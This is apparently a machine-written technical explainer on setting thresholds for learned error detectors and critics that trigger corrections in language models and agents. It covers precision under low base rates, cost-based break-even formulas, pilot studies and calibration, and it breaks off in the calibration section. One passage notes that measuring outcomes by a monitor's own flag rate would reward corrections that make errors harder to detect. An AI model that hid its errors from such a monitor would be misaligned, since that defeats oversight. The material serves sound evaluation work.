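# Setting the intervention threshold of a learned error detector when corrections are costly and few

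## What the threshold of an error detector decides

Language models make mistakes partway through long answers, and an early mistake tends to affect everything written after it. Some remedies add a learned error detector, a trained classifier that scores each new piece of text from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning an error is more likely. If the score is at or above a fixed threshold, the system flags the piece and intervenes, perhaps by regenerating a step, rolling back to an earlier point, or calling a stronger model or a person. Otherwise, the text stands and generation continues.

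Interventions take computation, time or somebody's attention, so a system may also have a correction budget, either an average rate over many answers or a hard cap within one. The threshold then determines which suspected errors the system uses that budget on.

*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Kim et al., 2026) describes a system with all of these parts. Its generator is a diffusion language model, which starts with a canvas of blank positions and fills them in, in this case in blocks of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). After each block, a detector uses the canvas to estimate how likely the final answer is to be correct. If the estimate is too low, the system blanks the whole block, samples four alternatives, and keeps the original unless an alternative scores higher. It can do this up to three times per problem. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school mathematics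 problems, the procedure raised a fine-tuned generator's accuracy from 68.7% to 78.8%, using 2.1 times the computation of plain decoding.

Their score is the reverse of an error score, since a high value means promising. Subtracting it from 1 gives an error score, and "regenerate below 0.5" becomes "regenerate above 0.5". The threshold stays at 0.5 in this case, but a published threshold of 0.85 on a correctness score becomes 0.15 on an error score, so anyone copying a threshold needs to check the score's direction first.

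The unit can be smaller than a block. In *BackPlay*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) score single tokens. Their one-billion-parameter set-up blanks only tokens with an error score above 0.75, and at most two per correction round. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version for reasoning steps that keeps everything before the earliest suspect step and regenerates the rest.

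These systems also use different definitions of "wrong", and every rate below depends on which definition is used. Liu and colleagues count a token as wrong if it differs from the reference text, while Oh and colleagues count a block as wrong if the finished answer is wrong, even when the block itself contains no mistake.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A flagged item is a detection if it is wrong and a false alarm if it is correct. A wrong item that is not flagged is a missed error. Most items should be correct and unflagged.

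In the first block of the GSM8K answers, plain decoding got 413 of the 1,319 problems wrong, so the base rate, the share of items that are wrong, was 31%. The detector's recall, the share of wrong items that it flags, was 76%, or about 314 errors detected and 99 missed. Its false-positive rate, the share of correct items that it flags, was 22%, or about 199 false alarms among 906 correct answers. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are wrong, was 61%, or 314 out of 513.

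Recall looks only at wrong items and the false-positive rate only at correct ones. Precision mixes the two groups, so it depends on how many of each there are:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The last column of the table applies the formula to the first-block results that Oh and colleagues report for four benchmarks. They used a detector trained on code for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and one trained on GSM8K for the other three.

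| Benchmark | Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31% | 76% | 22% | 61% |
| MATH-500 | 75% | 50% | 14% | 92% |
| Countdown | 64% | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| HumanEval | 77% | 98% | 58% | 85% |

On HumanEval, the detector flagged more than half of the correct programs, yet its precision was higher than on GSM8K. More than three quarters of the HumanEval programs were wrong, so even random flags would usually have been right. High precision can therefore reflect a weak generator as much as a good detector.

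Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so recall and the false-positive rate both fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, though not necessarily at every step. This trade-off comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how observers detect faint signals. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, describes the basic model, in which "signal" and "noise" cases overlap along a line of evidence and the observer responds to anything past a criterion. Acoustics Today (2021) explains that, of two equally sensitive observers, the conservative one has fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Calling an error detector "conservative" likewise describes where its threshold sits, not how good the detector is.

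AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's quality separately from the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. On partly written GSM8K answers, Oh and colleagues' detector reached 0.909, against 0.625 for the generator's confidence in its tokens when it placed them. A good AUROC means that good thresholds probably exist, but it doesn't show what they are.

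A detector's scores are calibrated when they match the observed frequency of errors, so that about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are wrong. On the same partial answers, the average gap between the scores and the observed frequencies was 0.093, and a simple rescaling cut it to 0.027 without changing the order of the items. A detector can therefore rank items well even when the chance of error at a score of 0.5 is not 50%.

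### Where 0.5 comes from

If the detector's score is calibrated, an item with score p is wrong with probability p. Flagging the item produces a wrong label with probability 1 − p, and leaving it alone produces one with probability p. Flagging is therefore better exactly when p is above 0.5, and no other threshold gives fewer wrong labels on average.

The only argument for a threshold of 0.5 is that it maximises accuracy, and it is sound for that purpose. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning algorithms aim to maximise accuracy and so use 0.5 implicitly. The scikit-learn guide *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* explains that this widely used Python library also hard-codes the cut-off at 0.5, but calls such hard-coded rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases."

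The rule changes as soon as the two mistakes have different costs. Let a false alarm cost a and a missed error cost m. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, p × m, exceeds the expected cost of a needless flag, (1 − p) × a. Rearranged, that means flagging when

p > a / (a + m)

If a false alarm and a missed error cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm costs four times as much as a missed error, the threshold is 0.8. If a missed error costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, it is 0.02. In a scikit-learn example, a classifier tuned to an insurance company's own measure of value ends up with a threshold of around 0.02. scikit-learn also notes that doctors looking for tumours will accept many false positives to avoid missing a cancer. A high threshold is not inherently prudent. When interventions are plentiful and low-cost and missed errors are costly,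 the correct threshold is well below 0.5, and a threshold of 0.9 is a mistake even though it looks cautious.

Rationed correction breaks the argument for 0.5 in several places.

A detector's scores are often not calibrated probabilities, sometimes by design. Oh and colleagues weighted their detector's training data so that correct and incorrect answers had equal total influence. As a result, a partial answer scores 0.5 when it is about as likely to end up correct as the generator's average sample. Roughly 69% of the generator's sampled GSM8K answers were correct, so if the training samples were similar, a score of 0.5 corresponds to about a 31% chance of error rather than 50%.

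The researchers also tried other signals with the same regeneration procedure, choosing the most accurate threshold for each on development problems. Converted to error scores, the best thresholds were 0.15 for the generator's confidence, 0.02 for asking the generator whether it was right, 0.3 for a simpler trained detector and 0.5 for the full one. The thresholds differed, even though the task and the kind of intervention were the same, because the four scores were on different scales.

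The assumption that false alarms and missed errors are equally harmful also fails. Labels matter here only because a flag triggers an intervention, which may leave the error in place or damage a correct step.

The derivation also assumes, without stating it, that flagging one step doesn't affect what the system can do later. The rule weighs the two costs for each step separately. But when corrections are capped, each one used leaves fewer for later steps. If thirty steps score above 0.5 and only ten corrections are available, the rule still flags all thirty, even if the detector is perfectly calibrated and the two costs are equal.

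### Ten corrections for a thousand steps

Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, of which 20 are wrong, and the system may correct up to ten. We keep the same detector throughout and change only its threshold.

With a loose threshold, the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 16 of the 20 wrong steps and 49 of the 980 correct ones. With a strict threshold, its recall is 50% and its false-positive rate is 0.2%, so it flags 10 of the wrong steps and about 2 of the correct ones.

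| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 16 | 10 |
| Correct steps flagged | 49 | about 2 |
| Precision | 25% | about 84% |
| Wrong labels in total | 53 | about 12 |
| Real errors reached with ten corrections | about 2.5 | about 8.4 |

The last row assumes that errors are spread evenly through the text and that the system corrects the first ten steps it flags. The number of real errors those corrections reach is then about ten times the precision. The strict threshold detects fewer errors than the looser one, but its corrections reach more than three times as many.

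With the loose threshold, the detector raises a flag about every 15 steps and uses up all ten corrections by around step 154. The other 846 steps, which contain about 17 of the 20 errors, get no correction. With the strict threshold, the corrections last until roughly step 836.

The loose threshold mislabels 53 steps, while a system that never flagged anything would mislabel only the 20 wrong ones. The loose threshold is therefore worse than no detector when judged by the number of mislabeled steps, the standard that justifies 0.5, even though its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate sounds small.

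The reason is the base rate, because even a small share of correct steps, such as 5%, is a large number when correct steps outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, crediting the idea to earlier work by Matthews. Axelsson imagined a small installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, and one security officer who could respond to only a few alarms. If the detector catches 70% of intrusions and falsely flags one harmless event in 100,000, about 58% of alarms are real. If the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and even a detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of around 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector far more than the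 ability to recognise intrusions.

The security officer's problem was partly one of trust, since people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. In software with a correction budget, the problem is that false alarms use up the corrections. The same arithmetic applies, and detectors that look respectable elsewhere do badly. On the 1,000 steps, a detector with the GSM8K rates from earlier, 76% recall and 22% false positives, flags about 15 wrong steps along with 216 correct ones. Precision drops from 61% to 7%, so ten corrections reach less than one real error on average.

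In practice, badly aimed corrections also improve accuracy less and require more computation than well-aimed ones. Liu and colleagues replaced their detector's scores with random numbers and left the rest of the correction procedure unchanged. With the generator producing two tokens per step on GSM8K, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 71.95%, while the average number of passes through the model rose from 109 to 156. Random correction still beat no correction, which scored 70.28%.

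In the example, the strict threshold finds more errors only if the budget is below about 41 corrections. It raises 12 flags, 10 of them real errors, so a budget above 12 adds nothing. The loose threshold finds about one error per four corrections and reaches 16 errors with 65 corrections. Whether the additional flags are worth correcting depends on their own accuracy, which is lower than the 25% average for all the loose threshold's flags. Moving from strict to loose adds 6 real errors and 47 false alarms, so only about 11% of the additional flags are right.

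The timing of corrections also matters. If the system could wait until all 1,000 steps existed and then correct the ten with the highest scores, the loose threshold would do no harm, because the top ten would be the same under either threshold. Liu and colleagues do something like this within each correction round, selecting the highest-scoring tokens among those that pass the threshold. A system that must act while the text is still being written can't compare a step with later ones, so it has to use the threshold to decide whether to correct that step.

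How much the threshold matters varies a lot between systems. When Oh and colleagues raised theirs from 0.1 to 0.9 on GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2%, while computation ranged from 1.79 to 2.61 times that of plain decoding. The threshold mostly affected computation there. Nearly a third of the answers were wrong without intervention, and the system kept the original block unless an alternative scored higher, which probably made false alarms wasteful more often than harmful. In the 1,000-step example, by contrast, 2% of steps contain errors, and a correction used in the wrong place can't be used again.

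## Measure what an intervention repairs and what it damages

The rule p > a / (a + m) depends on the loss from a false alarm (a) and the loss from a missed error (m), and both depend on what the intervention does. Setting a threshold therefore requires knowing how often the intervention corrects wrong items and how often it makes correct items wrong.

### The break-even probability

Take an item that is wrong with probability p. If it is wrong, the intervention makes it right with probability R (the repair rate), and the repair has value V. If it is correct, the intervention makes it wrong with probability D (the damage rate), at a loss of L. Each intervention also costs c, whatever its result. The expected gain from intervening is

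p × R × V − (1 − p) × D × L − c

Intervening pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

p > (D × L + c) / (R × V + D × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which is also the threshold if the detector's scores are calibrated. Multiplying V, L and c by the same number does not change this probability, so we can set V to 1 and express L and c relative to it. Only the costly-error row of the table uses a different V, to show the effect of changing V.

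| Case | R | D | V | L | c | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs and damages equally often, free | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Good repair, free | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Good repair, expensive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Good repair, expensive, errors very costly | 0.6 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.07 |
| Harmless and cheap | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Weak repair, cheap | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

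The familiar threshold of 0.5 applies when R equals D (the intervention spoils correct items as readily as it repairs wrong ones), V equals L and c is zero. Other combinations can also give 0.5, such as R = 0.6, D = 0.1 and c = 0.25, but it is not a natural default.

With R = 0.6 and D = 0.1, an intervention that uses no resources is worth making on any item with more than a 14% chance of being wrong. If each intervention uses resources worth 0.3 times the value of a repair, the break-even chance rises to 57%, even though the detector and the intervention are the same. A high threshold can therefore be right when interventions are resource-intensive, weak or destructive, while a lower one is better suited to cases where missed errors are serious or corrections are harmless.

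If c is as large as R × V, the break-even probability reaches 1, and the system shouldn't intervene even when an error is certain. The term c includes the computation, delay and human attention that a correction uses and, when corrections are capped, the benefit that correction could have had if saved for later.

Elkan derives the general rule for cost-sensitive classification from a table of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. For an intervention, the table looks like this, with costs measured from the state of affairs before the decision:

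| | Item is correct | Item is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Intervene | D × L + c | c − R × V |

Elkan's threshold is a / (a + m), where a is the extra cost of acting on a correct item and m is the saving from acting on a wrong one. Here a is D × L + c and m is R × V − c, so c cancels in the denominator, which gives the break-even formula.

Elkan also warns against measuring different entries from different baselines, and finds this mistake in the costs published with the German credit dataset. The equivalent mistake here is to count each repair twice, by charging a missed error R × V for the lost repair and also crediting a successful repair with R × V. In the expensive case above, this would lower the threshold from 0.57 to 0.31.

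The costs may differ from item to item. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment. Similarly, a mistake in an early step that later steps depend on has a larger V than a slip in the last line, and so a lower break-even.

### An accurate critic that lowered success rates

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a good detector triggers a poor intervention in *The Intervention Paradox*. Their detector, which they call a critic, is a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the task will fail. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a search. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on steps from tasks it hadn't seen in training.

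When the critic's predicted probability of failure passed 0.6, the system used either "rollback" or "append". Rollback undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Append kept the action and added a message warning that it might lead to failure. Each task allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

The researchers ran three agents on three benchmarks: HotPotQA (100 questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (30 tasks for a general assistant) and ALFWorld (202 household tasks in a simulator). They tried each of the two interventions with raw and with rescaled critic scores, for four set-ups in total. The last column gives the lowest and highest success rates among the four.

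| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
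| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No set-up beat the unaided agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax lost at least 25 points on each. Qwen did worse with the critic even though the critic's AUROC on Qwen's steps was 0.98, so detection wasn't the obvious weak point. Vasudev and colleagues attribute the damage to interventions in the first step or two of runs that were already on course. Some of these interventions set off others until the run had used all that the cap allowed.

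The only clear candidate for a gain is Qwen on ALFWorld, where the unaided agent failed 94% of the time. The best set-up added 2.8 points (p = 0.014), less than the four points the researchers calculate their experiment could reliably detect. They treat the result as evidence that the intervention helped, but not of how much.

They also calculated the most the intervention could gain with a perfect detector, which would intervene only on runs that would otherwise fail. On HotPotQA, this ceiling was 7.7 points of success rate for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Dividing each gain by the agent's failure rate gives repair rates of about 18%, 16% and 11%, so more than four fifths of each agent's failures would remain even with perfect detection. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points.

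Could a better threshold have rescued the critic? The researchers varied it for Qwen on HotPotQA, using rollback and rescaled scores.

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with critic | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |
| Points lost against the unaided 57% | 6 | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The best setting, 0.7, still lost three points. The ranking of the settings isn't very reliable, though, because a success rate near 50% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The 0.6 setting, which scored 51% here, averaged 54.7% over three runs in the main experiment. The sweep is decent evidence that no threshold in this range produced a large gain, but not that 0.7 is better than 0.8 or that 0.9 is too high.

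Intervening at random moments, as often as the critic did, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at a threshold of 0.6. On this benchmark, the critic's timing helped little, and most of the harm came from interrupting the agent at all. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. Repair and damage rates therefore depend on the model, task and intervention, and need to be measured again when any of these changes.

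### Whether to intervene at all, and where to put the threshold

Vasudev and colleagues propose a test to run before deployment. Let r be the share of failing tasks that succeed once the critic is on, d the share of succeeding tasks that fail once it is on, and p the agent's overall failure rate. The critic helps if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed about 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. Those values of r and d give a break-even failure rate of 82%. Qwen's rate was higher, so the test favoured switching the critic on. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each task, in which 16 of 134 failures became successes and 9 of 16 successes became failures, for a net gain of seven runs in 150, or 4.7 percentage points.

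Sixteen successes are too few to estimate d precisely. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval is about 33% to 77% for d and about 7% to 18% for r. Putting the ends of those intervals into the formula gives break-even failure rates from 64% to 91%, a range that includes the observed failure rate. On all 202 tasks, rollback gained one to two points rather than 4.7, so the pilot was right about the direction of the effect, partly by luck.

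The test resembles the break-even formula with V = L and c = 0, but its p is one number for the whole agent. It therefore gives a single yes-or-no answer for the whole system, whereas setting a threshold requires the probability that each particular item is wrong. Its r and d are rates over all tasks, including those in which the critic never intervened, while R and D describe what happens after a flag. If each item gets at most one intervention, r is the detector's recall multiplied by R, and d is its false-positive rate multiplied by D, so changing the threshold changes r and d.

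Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, write out this relationship in full:

fall in error rate = base rate × recall × R − (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate × D

The formula follows from counting repairs and damage, because a correction can lower the error rate only by repairing a wrong item and can raise it only by damaging a correct one.

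The 1,000-step example from the previous section shows that a threshold can pass the on-or-off test even when another threshold would do better. Suppose corrections are free and unlimited, with R = 0.6 and D = 0.1. The loose threshold flags 16 wrong steps and 49 correct ones, so it repairs 9.6 steps and damages 4.9. Its net gain is 4.7, which easily passes the test. The strict threshold flags 10 wrong steps and about 2 correct ones, so it repairs 6 and damages 0.2, for a higher net gain of 5.8.

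The strict threshold does better because only about 11% of the extra flags raised by the loose one are real errors. That is below the break-even of 14%, so as a group they do more harm than good. Averaging over all the loose threshold's flags hides this, because the flags that both thresholds raise are more often correct. The best threshold is where the next item to be flagged has exactly the break-even probability of being wrong.

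In addition, the on-or-off test will always match the sign of the change in success on the data used to measure r and d, because that change is, by definition, recoveries minus disruptions. The test makes a prediction only when someone measures r and d on some tasks and applies them to others, as the ALFWorld pilot did. Vasudev and colleagues expect such predictions to be unreliable across different kinds of task.

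Some of their counts are hard to reconcile with their success rates. The pooled figures for HotPotQA and GAIA list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, and 66 and 31 for Qwen, which would mean that the critic helped both agents. But the success rates on the same two benchmarks show no gain for either. The success rates are the safer guide because they come with results for each separate run. The finding of harm therefore stands, but the recovery and disruption rates for those benchmarks are doubtful.

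A high failure rate alone doesn't justify intervening. Vasudev and colleagues also tried the critic on single-attempt code repair, where Qwen failed 90% of the time and had no further steps in which to use a correction. Rollback changed success from 10.0% to 7.8%, and the warning left it unchanged. With 30 tasks that difference is noise, but the results fit the formula, since the break-even approaches 100% as r approaches zero.

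When more than half of a model's answers are already correct, an intervention gains more accuracy from a one-point drop in the share of correct answers it breaks than from a one-point rise in the share of wrong answers it fixes. *HalluPrism* (2026), a paper on errors in models that answer questions about images, proves this. The ratio between the two effects is accuracy divided by the error rate. With 98% of steps correct, as in the 1,000-step example, a one-point change in the share of correct steps broken therefore affects accuracy 49 times as much as a one-point change in the share of wrong steps fixed.

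### Interventions that do little damage

Rollback and warnings did badly because they disturbed agents in the middle of a plan. Narrower interventions can leave correct work almost untouched.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained a small network, or probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity, just before it writes the result of an addition, whether that result will be wrong. They trained the probe on bare three-digit sums, then applied it to 685 steps from school mathematics problems. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. For each flagged step, the system added a short remark that the step looked suspicious, repeated the equation up to the equals sign, and let the model recompute only that result.

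The best wordings repaired 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%), and the worst repaired 6.2%. Four of the five wordings left all 22 correct steps unchanged, and the fifth, a more forceful accusation, damaged one.

The data allow almost any threshold from 0 to 0.57. The measured R is 0.118 and the measured D is zero, so the break-even with free interventions is zero and the system should recheck every step. But D was measured on 22 correct steps, and no damage in 22 trials is compatible with a true damage rate of up to about 15%, which would raise the break-even to 0.57.

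The low repair rate also makes the threshold sensitive to the cost of intervening. Each repair takes about eight and a half interventions on steps that really are wrong. Even if interventions did no damage, a cost per intervention of 0.05 of a repair would put the break-even probability of error at 0.42, and a cost of 0.12 would rule out intervening altogether.

Polat and colleagues' chemistry system has a far higher repair rate because its interventions supply the answer. It extracts claims such as molecular formulas from a model's text and checks them against reference databases. When a check fails, it gives the model the reference value and asks it to try again. The system flags errors by lookup rather than with a learned detector, but the same measures apply. Across the kinds of claim tested, it repaired 80% to 97% of the errors it flagged, while its recall ranged from 19% to 94%.

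For molecular formulas, 22% of the models' claims were initially wrong, recall was 82% and the repair rate was 97%. If damage is ignored, these figures imply a final error rate of 4.5%, and the researchers observed about 4%. The system corrected 86 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. For formation energies (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms), it corrected 45 and damaged 18, and for crystal symmetry groups it corrected 5 and damaged 7.

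Polat and colleagues also tried to raise the low recall on formation energies by adding a second detector, which flagged a claim when the model gave different values on repeated attempts. Recall rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. The new detector flagged correct values at nearly the same rate as wrong ones, with a precision of 28% on one model, and it supplied no reference value for correcting the errors. Only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after regeneration. Asking the models to criticise their own answers without outside information was worse, fixing 35 formation-energy answers and breaking 55.

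A third case, from a medical language model, gives both rates in a form that can be used to set a threshold. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. When the signs of medical risk are strong enough, the system steers the next words away from those preferred by a copy of the model trained to make medical errors.

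| | All answers | Answers in which the system intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers made safe | 12.58% | 15.22% |
| Safe answers made wrong or uncertain | 1.84% | 6.78% |

With V = L and c = 0, the right-hand column gives a break-even of 0.31. The left-hand column would give 0.13, which is too low for a threshold because its rates include the many safe answers the system never changed. Together, the two columns imply that the system intervened in about 83% of the wrong answers and 27% of the safe ones.

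*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of interventions inside models that use tools, reports collateral damage over two different groups of correct cases for a similar reason. A damage rate is hard to use unless it is clear which cases it covers. A rate used to set a threshold has to cover the correct items that received the intervention.

The break-even of 0.31 also depends on what counts as a repair. Cui and colleagues count a safe answer that becomes uncertain as damage, but don't count a wrong answer that becomes uncertain as a repair. If they did, R would be 30.27% and the break-even would be 0.18. By their count, limiting the steering to 64 tokens kept most of the repairs (14.17%) but raised the damage to 9.32%, which puts the break-even at 0.40.

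Steering every answer, with no detector, lowered the medical model's scores on five of six general benchmarks and raised the sixth slightly. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its score fell from 66.67 to 60.00. With the probe as the detector, the system never intervened on those problems, and the score stayed at 66.67.

Calling a stronger model can produce a high repair rate with little visible harm. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters guided one with 0.6 billion. Of 400 problems, 152 went from having no correct answer in eight attempts to having at least one, and far fewer went the other way. However, a problem counts as damaged only if all eight guided attempts fail, so the guidance could spoil several correct attempts without changing the count.

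### Running a pilot

A pilot estimates R and D by comparing the same items with and without the intervention. The outcome it measures should be whatever the system's users care about. When Polat and colleagues looked at final answers rather than individual claims, their original system fixed only 28% of the errors that had reached an answer and made 8% of the correct answers wrong. Most of its flags concerned claims that did not affect the answer, so the repair rate for claims would have been a poor measure of the system's value.

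The next step is to collect flagged items, preferably with a lower threshold than the one likely to go into service. A strict threshold flags few correct items, which leaves few for measuring damage, as in the arithmetic experiment. A lower threshold also makes it possible to estimate R and D separately for different score ranges. Blatant errors may be easier or harder to repair than borderline ones, and the choice of threshold depends on the rates near the borderline.

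For each flagged item, the pilot keeps one version without the intervention and makes another with it, both continuing from the same point. Sorting the pairs gives a two-by-two table. These are invented results for 300 flagged items:

| | Correct after intervention | Wrong after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without intervention | 60 | 40 |
| Correct without intervention | 180 | 20 |

The top row gives R = 60/100 = 0.6 and the bottom row gives D = 20/200 = 0.1. The 95% intervals are roughly 50% to 69% for R and 7% to 15% for D. If interventions are free, the break-even ranges from 0.09, using the favourable end of both intervals, to 0.23, using the unfavourable end of both. If each intervention costs 0.3 of a repair, it ranges from 0.48 to 0.69. Even with 300 flagged items, these ranges are too wide to justify quoting the threshold to two decimal places.

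Those intervals assume independent items, but several flags from one answer, or several runs of one task, tend to succeed or fail together. The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks rather than single items. Polat and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their chemistry results. The net gain of 80 molecular formulas had an interval of 62 to 99. The net loss of two symmetry groups had an interval from a loss of ten to a gain of five, so there was no clear effect on symmetry groups.

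Pooling different kinds of task can also mislead. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), failed runs were easier to rescue overall if they contained visible, correctable evidence of the mistake. But one benchmark supplied 85% of those runs, and rescue rates for runs with the same kind of evidence were very different on other benchmarks.

If the outcome is the success of a whole task, the pilot also needs a second run without the intervention. Language models usually sample their words at random, so some tasks that succeeded will fail when simply rerun. On HotPotQA, picking the better of two runs without the intervention raised Qwen's success from 57% to 68%, so about 11 tasks in 100 must have changed from failure to success between the runs, and about as many from success to failure. In one set of 100 tasks with the critic on, Vasudev and colleagues counted 11 disruptions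 and 7 recoveries. Chance could explain all 11 disruptions, unless the matched starting conditions removed most of the variation, but it can't explain MiniMax's loss of more than 25 points.

Chance changes cancel out in the net result, but they inflate both R and D. If an intervention did nothing, its pilot would produce a break-even equal to the failure rate. Subtracting the plain rerun's rates removes most of this distortion. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot, comparing the attempts that a scripted retreat spoils with those lost under a placebo. On one task, the retreat spoiled 12.6 percentage points more than the placebo, with an interval from 0.8 to 24.2.

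In a live service it may be impossible to run the same request twice. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a system that checked all of the traffic under study for misbehaviour but corrected it in only a random part. The detector flagged 18.61% of checks without correction and 15.14% with it. Random assignment makes this a fair test of the overall effect, but without paired runs of the same request it can't separate repairs from damage. The study also measured the outcome by the detector's own flag rate, so a correction that made errors harder to detect would have looked like an improvement. Having people or an independent check grade a sample from both groups would show whether errors had actually fallen.

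## Turn the detector's score into a probability of error

A break-even probability of 0.14 or 0.57 works as a threshold only if the detector's scores are probabilities of error. A raw score of 0.57 might mean a 57% chance of error, but it could mean 3% if errors were much more common in the detector's training data than they are in use.

Some uses of a detector don't need probabilities. If the plan is to correct the 2% of items with the highest scores, only the order of the scores matters, and stretching or squeezing them doesn't change that order. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Know What You Don't Know* about process reward models, which score a partial solution by how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Uncalibrated scores work equally well for picking the best of several solutions. But a ranking that shows which items to correct first doesn't show whether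 the lowest-ranked item in that 2% is worth correcting.

A signal can rank answers better than another and still be worse calibrated. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 7,227 trivia questions and compared two signals of whether each answer was right. The probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer ranked slightly better than its stated confidence (AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74) but had a higher average calibration error (0.20 against 0.13).

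### Compare the scores with the outcomes

Checking calibration requires held-out items that someone has marked right or wrong. The usual method is to sort them into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plot the share of wrong items in each bin against the bin's average score. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated detector's points lie along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that errors are less frequent than the scores predict.

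Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all items in the bin) × |average score − share wrong|

ECE can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 steps have scores averaging 0.02, and 2% of them are wrong. The other 100 steps have scores averaging 0.9, but only 16 are wrong. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.74, or about 0.007, which looks excellent. But those 100 steps are the only ones a threshold is likely to flag, and their scores overstate the error rate by 74 percentage points on average.

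Park and colleagues' recalibrated reward model had an ECE of 0.004 on competition problems attempted by a small Llama model, which solved about 0.4% of them. The calibration error was 0.131 when every bin counted equally, regardless of how many items it held.

A detector can also get an ECE of zero by giving every item the same score, equal to the base rate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but relies on other measures to choose between methods, such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for correct). A constant score does poorly on this measure if a better detector can separate correct items from wrong ones.

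Small samples distort ECE too. With 100 items spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated detector would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

The most useful check for setting a threshold covers only the scores near it. If the aim is to flag items with at least an 80% chance of error, about 60 labelled items with scores near the threshold are enough to estimate the true error rate there to within roughly ten percentage points.

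### Three ways to rescale a score

Rescaling is easiest to describe in odds. A score s has odds of s / (1 − s), so 0.9 has odds of 9 and 0.5 has odds of 1. The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds.

**Temperature scaling** divides the score's log-odds by a single number, T, chosen to make the held-out outcomes as likely as possible. A T of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.1 into 0.25. The right T can depend heavily on the model being checked. Vasudev and colleagues fitted temperatures of 2.27, 8.81 and 1.05 to the same critic for three different agents. Fitting one number takes little data, but the method always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

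**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, A and B:

log-odds of error = A × (log-odds of the score) + B

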